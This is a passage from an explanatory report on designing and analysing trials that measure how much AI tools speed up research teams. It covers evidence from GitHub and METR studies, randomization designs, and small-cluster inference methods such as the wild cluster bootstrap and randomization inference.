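### When activity rises faster than results

The best recent evidence comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made about 180% more *commits* (small batches of changes to a project), worked on about 50% more projects,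 and published only 30% more releases.

The gap was even wider for lines of code. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

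This wasn't a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they are becoming busier. Adopting Docker, a non-AI programming tool, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, which suggests how large that bias could be. Some of the gap between 741% and 20% may also be due to lag, because the main estimates cover the first 30 weeks and the effect on releases built up gradually. But lag wouldn't explain a gap that large unless releases later rose several times over.

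The study's results also depend heavily on the choice of outcome. Demirer and colleagues capped extreme values, and avoided logs because so many developers had weeks with no commits. They measured each developer's change relative to that developer's own past, so the published figures are averages of individual percentage changes, not changes in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. In their data, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. The relative measure also excluded most developers from the analysis of releases, because they had no earlier releases to compare against.

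A lab could try to estimate research progress from activity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, did this in 2026 using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that research takes both coding and other work, that researchers used to spend half their time on each, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

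The estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, because two effects nearly cancel. If they are hard to substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code is worth little. Extra code is worth more if they are easy to substitute, but part of the increase then comes from researchers spending more of their time on coding, so AI sped up coding by less.

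Other assumptions matter much more. The simple model gives 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83, the midpoint Kwa used, reduces the estimate to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a gain of 1.6.

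Kwa's central estimate was about a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagreed. The lab's overall progress also depends on computing power, and one formula Kwa cites converts a 2.8-fold gain for researchers into 1.8 times the overall pace. The same eightfold rise in code could therefore mean quite different speedups, and measuring the code more precisely would not narrow the range much. A trial that recorded both code and wins would provide a rough check on the conversion from code to speedup.

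Both cases suggest that AI could increase experiments and small wins much more than large ones. For the example lab, the most reasonable main outcome is still the number of wins above a threshold, set high enough that the lab would care about each one. The capped total is a useful second outcome, because a ratio well below the count's would suggest that the extra wins are mostly small. The lab should choose both outcomes, the threshold and the cap before the trial begins. It should also publish the size of every win, so readers can see whether a giant one occurred and which group it came from.

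## Assigning teams so that each one tells more

So far, the example lab has split its 30 teams into two groups purely at random. But the lab knows what each team works on, how much computing power it has and what it produced last year. It can use this knowledge to make the two groups more alike, or go further and compare each team with itself across periods. How much either approach helps depends mostly on how steady each team's outcome is from one period to the next.

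### Making the groups alike

In *pair matching*, the lab ranks its teams by last year's output, pairs each team with its neighbor in the ranking, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two gets the new system. It then analyzes the 15 differences within pairs. If paired teams would have had similar results without the new system, these differences vary less than the results, so the estimate is more precise.

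*Stratification* sorts the teams into larger sets and splits each set in half. If the lab knows which 4 of its teams are exceptional, it can put them in their own set to guarantee a two-two split, which chance alone would give only 40% of the time. It can also make each research area a set, in case one area has an unusually good year.

The small number of teams limits both methods. Three research areas, two levels of computing budget and three levels of past output make 18 sets, so 30 teams average fewer than two per set. Zhou, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained randomization and statistical inference for multi-arm parallel cluster randomized controlled trials*, warn about such sparse sets and note that matching restricts how researchers can analyze the results. Pairing also estimates the variation less precisely, from 15 differences instead of 30 separate results, so the true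 effect has to be 3.0 standard errors for 80% power instead of 2.9. Pairing therefore reduces power unless it removes at least 7% of the variance. If the lab disbands a team halfway through, it also loses that team's partner from the comparison.

*Constrained randomization* can balance several characteristics at once. The lab lists the possible ways to split its teams, or a large random sample of them, and gives each split a score:

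score = sum over characteristics of (difference between the two groups' averages)² / variance of the characteristic

If the groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations in past output and by 0.5 in computing budget, the score is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. The lab keeps the splits with the lowest scores, commonly the best tenth, and picks one of them at random. When the two characteristics are unrelated, an ordinary random split of 30 teams scores about 0.27 on average, while the best tenth score below about 0.03.

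Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a malaria-testing trial in 48 Lagos shops, which they divide into three groups of 16. An ordinary random draw split the shops from one of the city's two regions 6, 2 and 8 among the groups, while a constrained draw split them 6, 5 and 5.

The method works badly with very few teams, because too few acceptable splits remain. Eight teams can be split evenly in only 70 ways, so keeping the best tenth leaves seven. The example lab doesn't have this problem, since its 30 teams can be split in about 155 million ways. It still has to choose the characteristics carefully, because balancing on irrelevant ones leaves less room to balance the ones that matter. Zhou and colleagues also repeat an earlier recommendation to adjust the final analysis for every characteristic used in the balancing.

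### What past output can predict

That adjustment is where most of the precision comes from. Split each team's result into a part that its past output predicts and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance, s². If the predictable part accounts for a share R² of the total, subtracting it leaves:

remaining variance = (1 − R²) × s²

The number of teams needed falls by the same factor, 1 − R², and the standard error falls by its square root.

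The adjustment helps a lot when an outcome is steady from year to year. If the number of experiments a team runs in one year has a correlation of 0.8 with the number it runs in the next, R² is 0.64 and the adjustment leaves 36% of the variance. If the standard deviation between teams is half the mean, the smallest detectable speedup then falls from 1.53 to 1.32. Without the adjustment, the lab would need 42 teams in each group to detect a speedup that small.

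Rare wins are much harder to predict. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5 between teams, one year of past wins predicts only 20% of the variation in underlying rates, and those rates account for 20% of the variation in the next year's count. R² is therefore 20% of 20%, or 4%, which helps about as much as adding one team. Pairing teams on last year's wins would do slight harm, because this 4% is less than the 7% lost by pairing.

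IDinsight's *when to collect baseline data and when not to part 2* recommends collecting baseline data especially when a trial can't add participants, but notes that the data's value depends on how strongly the outcome correlates over time. The example lab can't add teams, but it can look for better predictors than past wins. Research leads could forecast each team's wins before the assignment. The lab could also count the ideas each team already has in late-stage testing. With a long lag, these ideas will produce many of the wins adopted during the trial, whichever system the team gets. Nobody has published how well either measure predicts wins, so the lab would have to check both against its own records.

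A common alternative is to subtract each team's past output from its output during the trial and compare the changes. This seems like a natural way to remove differences between teams, but it assumes that a team with one more win last year would have had one more this year. If a is the correlation between the two years, the variance relative to ignoring the past altogether is:

subtracting past output: 2(1 − a)

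adjusting for past output: 1 − a²

For experiments, with a correlation of 0.8, these come to 0.40 and 0.36, so the choice hardly matters. For wins, the correlation is 0.2 and they come to 1.60 and 0.96. Subtraction would therefore give the comparison 60% more variance than ignoring the old records. McKenzie (2012) makes the same argument about noisy outcomes such as business profits in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*.

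### Measuring many times

McKenzie mainly suggests measuring noisy outcomes several times at short intervals, so that the noise averages out. The best-known trial with few units and many measurements took place in Indian textile plants. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. They had only 14 treated plants and 6 control plants, belonging to 17 firms, but more than 100 weeks of records on quality, inventory and output. They found that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

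This was possible because a weaving plant produces cloth every week, and a plant with many defects one week will probably have many the next. Suppose the defect rates in any two weeks at the same plant have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging 50 weeks of results and adjusting for the 50 weeks before the trial would cut the variance of the estimated effect to 2% of what a single week's comparison would give, and the standard error to about a seventh.

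This calculation is too optimistic, because neighboring weeks are usually more alike than distant ones. Lewis (2026), in *McKenzie Told You to Add More Survey Rounds*, describes work by Burlig, Preonas and Woerman showing that trials with many measurements are underpowered if their planners assume a constant correlation between measurements. Adding weeks also can't average out an event that changes a whole plant. If one of six control plants loses its best manager, the loss affects every later week at that plant.

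Teams run experiments every week, and a busy team tends to stay busy, but wins are much rarer. A typical team's weekly record for a year would be 51 zeros and a one, which contains no more information about the team's rate of wins than the yearly total. Adjusting for all 52 weekly figures would still remove only 4% of the variance.

### Staggering the rollout

A lab that wants every team to have the new system by the end of the year can use a *staggered rollout*, introducing the system in waves and randomizing the order in which teams get it. Suppose the example lab gives the system to six teams at a time, in months 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. It can then compare each team's work before and after the team gets the system, and in most months it can also compare teams that have the system with teams that are still waiting.

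The lab needs that second comparison because research may speed up during the year for other reasons, such as a new computing cluster. In a before-and-after comparison, that gain would look like an effect of the AI system. But no team has the system in the first two months and every team has it in the last two, so for a third of the year the lab can't compare teams with and without it. In the months between, the two groups are often uneven, for instance 6 teams against 24.

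For experiments, a staggered rollout compares teams with themselves, which reduces the variance to 56% of what simple random assignment would give. Adjusting for last year's output, without staggering, reduces it further, to 36%. For wins, a team's past is such a poor predictor that the staggered rollout has 64% more variance than simple random assignment.

Lag also shrinks the measured speedup more in this design than in the simple one, because the teams being compared have mostly had the system for only a few months. If the average lag is nine months and the lab counts all wins adopted during the year, a true doubling of research speed would appear as a speedup of about 1.23, compared with 1.45 in the simple design.

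Researchers can also study staggered adoption without randomizing it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without the tools, an assumption a lab can avoid by randomizing the order of adoption. They found that the tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. If teams in a lab share reviewers, extra code from the first teams to get the system could slow the teams still waiting for it, which would make the system look better than it is.

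### Switching the system on and off

The lab could go further and use a *crossover* design, in which each team works both with and without the system. For example, half the teams could have it for the first six months and the other half for the last six. Each team serves as its own control, so lasting differences between teams cancel out. This cuts the variance to 20% of the simple design's for experiments, but only to 80% for wins, because luck in the timing of wins doesn't cancel.

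Crossover designs work when an effect appears quickly and stops when the treatment stops. Research wins arrive an average of nine months after the work that produces them, so much of the work that teams do with the system turns into wins after they have lost it. If the true speedup is 2, teams would adopt wins at 1.27 times the normal rate while they had the system and at 1.18 times, on average, while they didn't, so the lab would report a speedup of 1.08. Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments to let the first one wear off, but here the lab would have to wait 21 months for 90% of the earlier work's wins to arrive.

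Lasting skills cause the same kind of error. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the Indian firms nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap remained between them and the control plants. A research team may similarly keep the tools it built with an AI system, or the habit of running more experiments in parallel. If the true speedup is 1.5 and teams keep half of the gain after losing the system, the crossover design would give an estimate of 1.33 even without a lag.

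People can also get worse at working without AI. A developer in one of METR's trials compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If researchers are slower without the system than they were before they ever used it, the crossover design will overstate the speedup.

The Indian follow-up also suggests that control teams may learn from the others, which is a problem for every design with a control group. In the earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) reported that few practices had spread from one firm to another, but many had spread within firms, from the plants in the experiment to the others. Teams in one lab are more like plants in one firm than like separate firms, so the control teams will probably pick up more the longer the trial lasts.

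### Randomizing tasks

The lab can get far more units by randomizing tasks instead of teams. Each team lists the tasks it plans to do, and a coin toss decides whether it may use the new system on each one. Differences between teams cancel out, as in the crossover design, but the lab has an answer as soon as the tasks are finished.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they already knew well. Before each task was randomly assigned, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The analysis adjusted for these forecasts because a few difficult tasks in one group could otherwise hide the effect of the AI.

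Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. The measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used an editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current systems. But the developers' wrong estimates are still strong evidence that a lab shouldn't rely on its researchers' impressions.

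The trial was also precise for one with only 16 developers. Its interval implies a standard error of about 8%, so it could have detected a speedup of 1.25. Suppose Becker and colleagues had instead let eight developers use AI on every task and barred the other eight from using it. If developers' average times differed by about 30% after adjusting for the forecasts, the smallest detectable speedup would have been about 1.67.

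METR (2026) described a second study, which began in August 2025 and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, the 10 returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the 47 new recruits an estimated 4% less, but both intervals included no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the developers could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

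Suppose every task takes an hour without AI. With AI, half take 55 minutes and half take 20, so the true speedup is 1.6. If developers keep half of the 20-minute tasks out of the trial, the trial will show a speedup of 1.38.

METR saw problems after the coin toss too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

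In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of selection in the tasks that developers did submit. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD got a reduction of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to give a high figure and notes that no such exercise can really correct for missing data.

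METR considered randomizing whole developers as an alternative, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more would refuse to take part, and METR notes that the design has lower power. An AI lab is in a better position because, as the employer, it can draw tasks from each team's existing work queue instead of asking for submissions, and it can require people to finish them.

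If each of the example lab's 300 researchers did ten two-hour tasks, and the results were as noisy as in METR's first trial, the lab could detect a speedup of about 1.07. That is much smaller than any speedup it could detect by counting wins, and the tasks would take each researcher less than a week. But the trial would measure only the speedup on tasks, and much of research progress happens outside them.

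Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Because a team must list its tasks before the coin toss, the trial doesn't count the benefit of an AI system suggesting a better task. It also leaves out projects that nobody would attempt without AI. Some developers told METR that they took on different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents.

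Task times can also overstate a research speedup. Suppose tasks of this kind take up 40% of the time between having an idea and adopting it, and the rest goes to waiting for computing power, large training runs and decisions about what to try. If the new system makes the tasks twice as fast and changes nothing else, the whole process takes 80% as long, a speedup of only 1.25. A lab also can't safely assume that a result for one kind of task holds for another. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that whether AI helps or hurts depends on developers' expertise, how new the task is and how mature the code is.

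### The designs in the example lab

For its main trial, the example lab should probably use constrained randomization and adjust for past output. This makes the comparison of wins only slightly more precise, but it takes almost no extra effort and makes the secondary comparison of experiments much more precise. A separate task trial could show within weeks whether the new system speeds up everyday work. The lab should avoid staggering or switching if it wants to count wins.

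The table applies each design to a one-year trial in which the lab counts all wins adopted during that year. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between successive years for experiments, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 between teams' underlying rates of wins, and an average lag of nine months. The numbers of teams are multiples of what simple random assignment would need for the same precision, before any effect of the lag.

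| Design | Teams needed, experiments | Teams needed, wins | Apparent speedup in wins when the true one is 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random assignment | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | Stronger teams may land in one group |
| Pairs matched on last year's output | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.45 | Losing one team wastes its partner |
| Constrained randomization with adjustment for last year's output | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.45 | Past wins predict little |
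| Subtracting last year's output | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.45 | Adds the luck of last year's wins |
| Staggered rollout in five waves | 0.56 | 1.64 | 1.23 | Late waves have little time with the system |
| Switching after six months | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.08 | Wins and skills carry over |
| Randomizing 3,000 tasks | Detects a speedup of 1.07 on tasks | Can't measure wins | Can't measure wins | Leaves out the choice of what to work on |

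## Standard errors and bootstrap tests with few teams

After the trial, the lab has to judge whether the difference between its two groups is larger than luck would produce. Most analysts would run a regression and compare the estimated effect with its standard error. In an evenly split trial with 30 similar teams, the usual standard error is about right. With only 6 teams, or with only 2 teams using the new system, it tends to be too small, so a useless system looks effective too often.

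### What the usual output gets wrong

Suppose the outcome is the number of experiments each researcher completes. The lab regresses these 300 counts on an indicator that equals 1 for researchers with the new system and 0 for the rest. The indicator's coefficient is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Because teammates' results are related, the analyst uses a *cluster-robust standard error*. To calculate it, the software adds up the *residuals* within each team, where a residual is the gap between a researcher's result and the group's average. It then squares the team sums and adds them together. If a team had a good year, its members' residuals tend to add up rather than cancel out. The method works however closely teammates' results are related, but it needs many teams of similar weight.

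With few teams, the squared deviations are too small because the software measures each team's deviation from a group average that includes that team. In a group of n equal teams, they add up to about n − 1 times the true variance between teams, when they should add up to n times. Standard software multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of teams, but in an evenly split trial this makes up only about half of the shortfall.

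Using a cutoff of 1.96, which suits only large trials, causes a second error. The *t-distribution* gives higher cutoffs when there are fewer *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent deviations behind the estimate. The table shows how often a useless system would produce a significant result if teams of 10 were split evenly and their averages followed a bell curve.

| Number of teams | Cluster-robust error, cutoff of 1.96 | Cluster-robust error, t cutoff with G − 1 degrees of freedom | Team averages, t cutoff with G − 2 degrees of freedom |
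|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.4% | 5% |
| 6 | 15% | 8.1% | 5% |

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warned that standard tests can give too many false positives with between five and thirty clusters. False positives can be even more common in real data than the table suggests. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, used survey data on up to 1.5 million American teenagers and randomly assigned an invented policy, which had no effect, to between 15 and 35 states. They tested for an effect at the 5% level and repeated this 10,000 times for each setup. Tests that treated every teenager as independent found an effect 42% to 62% of the time. Cluster-robust standard errors lowered the rate to between 25% and 32% when each state in each year was a separate cluster, and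 to between 7% and 10% when each state was a single cluster.

A lab with monthly figures would repeat the mistake of clustering by state and year if it treated each team's months as separate clusters. It can check its method in the same way before the trial, by assigning an imaginary AI system to random teams in last year's results thousands of times and counting how often the test finds an effect.

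The choice of cluster can also change a conclusion drawn from real data. MacKinnon and colleagues used the same survey data to estimate how the minimum wage affected teenage employment. The estimate was 5.3 standard errors below zero without clustering, but only 1.4 with clustering by state.

### Comparing team averages

The simplest remedy is to compare team averages, as in the power calculations, with an ordinary two-sample t-test. The cutoff for the t-statistic is 2.05 for 30 teams, 2.31 for 10 and 2.78 for 6. The test assumes that the teams are independent and that their averages roughly follow a bell curve.

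The test also assumes that the two groups vary equally, but violating this assumption matters little when the groups are the same size. Suppose the new system leaves average output unchanged but makes the standard deviation between teams 1.5 times as large. With 15 teams in each group, the false positive rate stays close to 5%. With 5 teams using the system and 25 control teams, it rises to about 13%, because the test estimates the variation mostly from the control teams, which vary less. Estimating each group's variance separately removes most of this error.

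The right cutoff controls false positives, but a small trial can still reliably detect only large differences. The smallest detectable difference is 1.06 standard deviations of the team outcome in the example lab, and it rises to about 2 with 10 teams and about 3 with 6.

### Correcting the standard error

A lab that wants to adjust for past output will usually need a regression. Regression residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors, so two corrected standard errors enlarge them. MacKinnon and colleagues call these CV2 and CV3, and the usual version CV1. For a simple comparison of equal-sized teams, CV2 equals the t-test's standard error with separate variances for the two groups.

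CV3 is a *jackknife*. The lab recalculates the effect with each team left out in turn and measures how much the estimate moves:

standard error² = (G − 1)/G × sum over teams of (estimate without the team − full estimate)²

In the invented 12-team trial described earlier, the teams with the new system averaged 7 million chip-hours less than the others. Without team L, which had the giant win, they averaged 2.8 million more. The jackknife standard error is about 10.4 million, and team L accounts for 82% of the sum of squared changes used to calculate it. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting how the estimate changes when each cluster is left out, which would be more informative here than the p-value.

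In the evenly split example lab, CV1 is about 2% too small on average and CV3 about 2% too large, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more when clusters are uneven. In the tests with an invented policy, CV3 reduced the false positive rate from 7–10% to 5–7%.

### Unequal teams and few treated teams

No number of clusters guarantees that the usual standard error is safe. MacKinnon and colleagues say that 20 can be enough in very favorable cases, while 200 can be too few in bad ones. They cite simulations in which one cluster contains half the observations and the false positive rate approaches 50%, even with 201 clusters. Economists who study American corporate law face this problem because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware.

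One large team can dominate a lab's regression in the same way. If a team has 150 of the lab's 300 researchers, its good or bad luck counts as much as all the other teams' combined. Giving each team equal weight solves this, but the lab then estimates the effect on the average team instead of the average researcher.

Giving the system to only a few teams causes a similar error, however many control teams there are. With one treated team, the treated group's average is that team's average. The team's residuals therefore add up to zero, and the standard error contains no information about how much treated teams vary. The next table gives CV1 for a lab with 30 equal teams.

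| Teams with the new system | CV1 as a share of the true standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 15 | 98% |

A lab that tries a new system on one or two teams before a wider release therefore shouldn't trust the regression output, even if it has 28 teams to compare them with. CV3 reduces the problem but still gives too many false positives when very few teams are treated.

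### The wild cluster bootstrap

A *bootstrap* test creates artificial data sets from the real one and uses them to find out how large a result luck can produce. Cameron and colleagues proposed the *wild cluster bootstrap* for data with few clusters. For the example lab, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the usual t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its cluster-robust standard error.
2. Fit the regression again with the effect of the new system fixed at zero, and record each researcher's prediction and residual.
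3. Toss a coin for each team. On heads, leave the team's residuals alone. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
4. Add the residuals back to the predictions to create an artificial data set in which the system has no effect.
5. Run the original regression on the artificial data and record its t-statistic.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are larger than the real one, ignoring signs.

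Flipping a whole team at once preserves the correlations within each team, and the artificial data have the same team sizes and treated teams as the real data. If those features make the usual standard error too small, they will generally do the same in the artificial data, so the cutoff adjusts. With the invented policy, the bootstrap's false positive rate was between 5% and 6% when clustering by state.

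Six teams allow only 2^6, or 64, patterns of signs. Suppose the three teams with the system average 8, 7 and 6 experiments per researcher, and the others average 5, 4 and 3. Only keeping every sign or reversing every sign gives a t-statistic as large as the real one. Counting these two ties gives a p-value of 2/64, or 3.1%, while counting only larger values gives zero, so a lab with this few teams should count ties. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a version that draws from six possible multipliers instead of two, which gives six teams 46,656 patterns. With thirty teams, two multipliers are enough to give over a billion patterns.

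The bootstrap errs in the opposite direction from CV1 when few teams are treated. A large real effect leaves large residuals in step 2, which produce large artificial t-statistics. With one treated team, the test may almost never find an effect. If CV1 gives a tiny p-value and the bootstrap gives a large one, the lab should distrust both.

Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2018), in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, worked out when the method is valid with a fixed, small number of clusters. They proved that a version that doesn't divide the estimated effect by its standard error has a false positive rate of at most 5% in the limit, as the number of people in each cluster grows. For the version described above, the rate can exceed 5%, but by no more than about 0.8 percentage points with eight or more clusters. The guarantee depends on using coin tosses, so it doesn't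 extend to the six-multiplier version.

It also requires that clusters not differ dramatically in size and that the explanatory variables have a similar pattern in each. For a comparison of two groups, every cluster must contain the same proportion of people with the new system. A trial that assigns whole teams violates this condition, because each team's proportion is either 0 or 1. Canay and colleagues suggest merging clusters to balance them. The example lab could merge its 30 teams into 15 equal-sized pairs, each with one treated team and one control team.

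The remaining condition is that luck within each cluster averages out to a bell curve as the cluster grows, and pairing doesn't satisfy it. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that this condition excludes even the simplest kind of shared luck, in which one event raises or lowers everyone's results equally. If a team loses its best researcher, for example, the effect doesn't average out just because the team has more members. The condition is least plausible for wins, since each win belongs to the whole team. The example lab can therefore rely on the guarantee somewhat for experiments per researcher but very little for wins.

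### The Ibragimov and Müller test

MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a test by the economists Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller. The lab estimates the effect separately in each cluster, averages the estimates, and uses their spread to calculate a standard error. A single team either has the system or doesn't, so the lab can't estimate the effect from one team alone and again has to merge teams.

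With 15 matched pairs, the lab would calculate 15 differences and compare their average with a t cutoff of 2.14. With five blocks of six teams, it would have five estimates and a cutoff of 2.78. Larger blocks make each estimate more likely to follow a bell curve but leave fewer estimates, which reduces power.

This test needs independent clusters and estimates that roughly follow a bell curve, but Canay and colleagues note that it doesn't need explanatory variables to have a similar pattern in every cluster. The difference in the number of experiments between two teams might come close to a bell curve, but the difference in wins usually won't, since it will often be zero, one or minus one.

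### When team totals have heavy tails

The methods so far assume that no team's result dwarfs the rest. That assumption can fail if the lab compares total win sizes and their tail index is between 1 and 2, because the variance is then infinite. Chiang and colleagues prove that, for cluster totals with an index above 1 and up to 2, the t-statistic's distribution approaches a bell curve as clusters are added if and only if the index is 2. CV2, CV3 and the jackknife don't help, because they correct the standard error without reducing the largest total's influence.

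They also prove that the wild cluster bootstrap is *inconsistent* when the index is between 1 and 2. The distribution of the artificial t-statistics does not converge to the distribution that the real t-statistic would have across repeated trials, even as the number of clusters grows.

The proof ranks the cluster totals by size and separates each total's size from its sign. Both would change if the trial were repeated, but the bootstrap redraws only the signs and keeps the original sizes. This causes no problem in a large sample if the variance is finite, because the largest total becomes negligible and the squared sizes add up to nearly the same amount in each trial. If the variance is infinite, the largest total remains a substantial part of the sum, so the bootstrap result depends on how large that total happened to be.

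In the invented trial, team L saved 60 million chip-hours, 52.5 million more than the average team. In every artificial trial, team L is either 52.5 million above the average or 52.5 million below it, at minus 45 million. But if the trial were really repeated, team L would probably have an ordinary year, and perhaps no team would have a giant win.

Inconsistency doesn't always cause too many false positives. If the lab tossed a coin to decide which team in each pair got the system, and the system had no effect on any team, each pair's difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. A test that randomly flips those signs is therefore valid even with infinite variance. Without pairs, the risk of excess false positives is greater when the two groups differ in size.

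Chiang and colleagues propose *score subsampling* as a replacement. The lab draws many random subsets of its teams and, for each, calculates a t-statistic for the difference between the subset's estimate and the full trial's. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these t-statistics replace −1.96 and 1.96 as cutoffs. Unlike the bootstrap, this method lets the largest total vary, since some subsets include the giant win and others don't. The lab doesn't need to estimate the tail index.

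The theory requires subsets that contain many teams but only a tiny fraction of all the teams, and a lab with 30 teams can't meet both conditions. With subsets of 6, the t-statistics would vary widely because 6 teams are so few. With subsets of 20, two-thirds of the subsets would include any given giant win, and the subsets would overlap too much to resemble separate trials. Chiang and colleagues suggest trying a range of subset sizes and choosing one where the cutoff is stable, but with 30 teams the cutoff may not be stable at any size.

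Their simulations used 50 clusters, 10 of them treated. Subsampling came closest to the intended 95% coverage across tail indices from 1.1 to 2, while the usual methods fell far short at low indices. These results are encouraging but don't show that the method works with 30 teams. The simulations also differ from a lab, where the heavy tail would come from the size of the wins rather than the number of people in each cluster.

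That difference rules out their other proposal, which weights each cluster by the inverse of its size, because it assumes that individual results have a finite variance. In simulations with 50 clusters, the proposal had a false positive rate of 7% to 9%, compared with 9% to 27% for the usual method. In the example lab, every team has 10 people, so the weights would all be equal and the estimate wouldn't change.

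### Choosing a method

For a count or a capped total, the example lab should compare team averages and apply the t cutoff of 2.05. If it adjusts for past output, it should use CV3 and check that the wild cluster bootstrap gives a similar p-value. It should also adjust for only a few characteristics, because MacKinnon and colleagues report that false positives become more common as a regression includes more variables. If it paired its teams, it should test the 15 differences within pairs. A lab should rely on a test based on the random assignment if it has about a dozen teams or fewer, if either group has six or fewer, if its outcome is an uncapped total, or if the other methods disagree.

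## Testing by re-running the assignment

With few teams or heavy-tailed results, a standard error can misstate how much the result varies by chance. But a lab that assigned its teams at random knows one source of chance exactly, because it drew the split from a known list of possible splits. *Randomization inference* compares the real result with the results that every other split on the list would have given.

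*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) traces the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who explained it in 1935 using a tea-tasting experiment. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone in first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a colleague who was only guessing would have had a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

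### Eight teams, 70 assignments

Suppose a lab gives a new AI system to four of its eight teams. Over the year, the four treated teams save 1, 2, 3 and 40 million chip-hours, and the four control teams save 0, 1, 2 and 4 million. The treated teams average 11.5 million and the control teams 1.75 million, so the treated teams seem to have saved 6.6 times as much.

The lab starts from the *sharp null hypothesis*, which is that the AI system changed no team's outcome at all. If so, the team that saved 40 million chip-hours would have saved 40 million without the new system too. The lab then knows what every team would have done in either group, and it can work out the result of every trial it might have run:

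1. Choose a statistic, such as the treated average minus the control average.
2. List every assignment that the design allowed.
3. For each assignment, leave the teams' results as they are, change which teams count as treated, and recalculate the statistic.
4. Find the share of assignments, including the real one, that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

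The eight results always add up to 53, so the difference in averages is larger whenever the treated total is larger. The real treated total is 46. Another assignment reaches at least 46 only if it treats the team with 40 and three teams that total at least 6. The remaining results are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the three include the 4, any two others will do except the 0 with a 1, which gives 13 ways. If they don't, they have to be the 3 with a 1 and a 2, or the 3 with both 2s, which gives another 5. In all, 18 of the 70 assignments have a treated total of at least 46, so the one-sided p-value is 18/70, or about 0.26.

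The lab could compare ranks instead. If tied teams each get their average rank, the treated teams rank 2.5, 4.5, 6 and 8, for a total of 21. Sixteen assignments give a total of 21 or more, so the p-value is 0.23. Doubling gives two-sided p-values of 0.51 for the earlier test and 0.46 for this one. Although one group's average is more than six times the other's, assigning teams this way would often produce a gap that large even if the system were useless.

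### Why the test is exact

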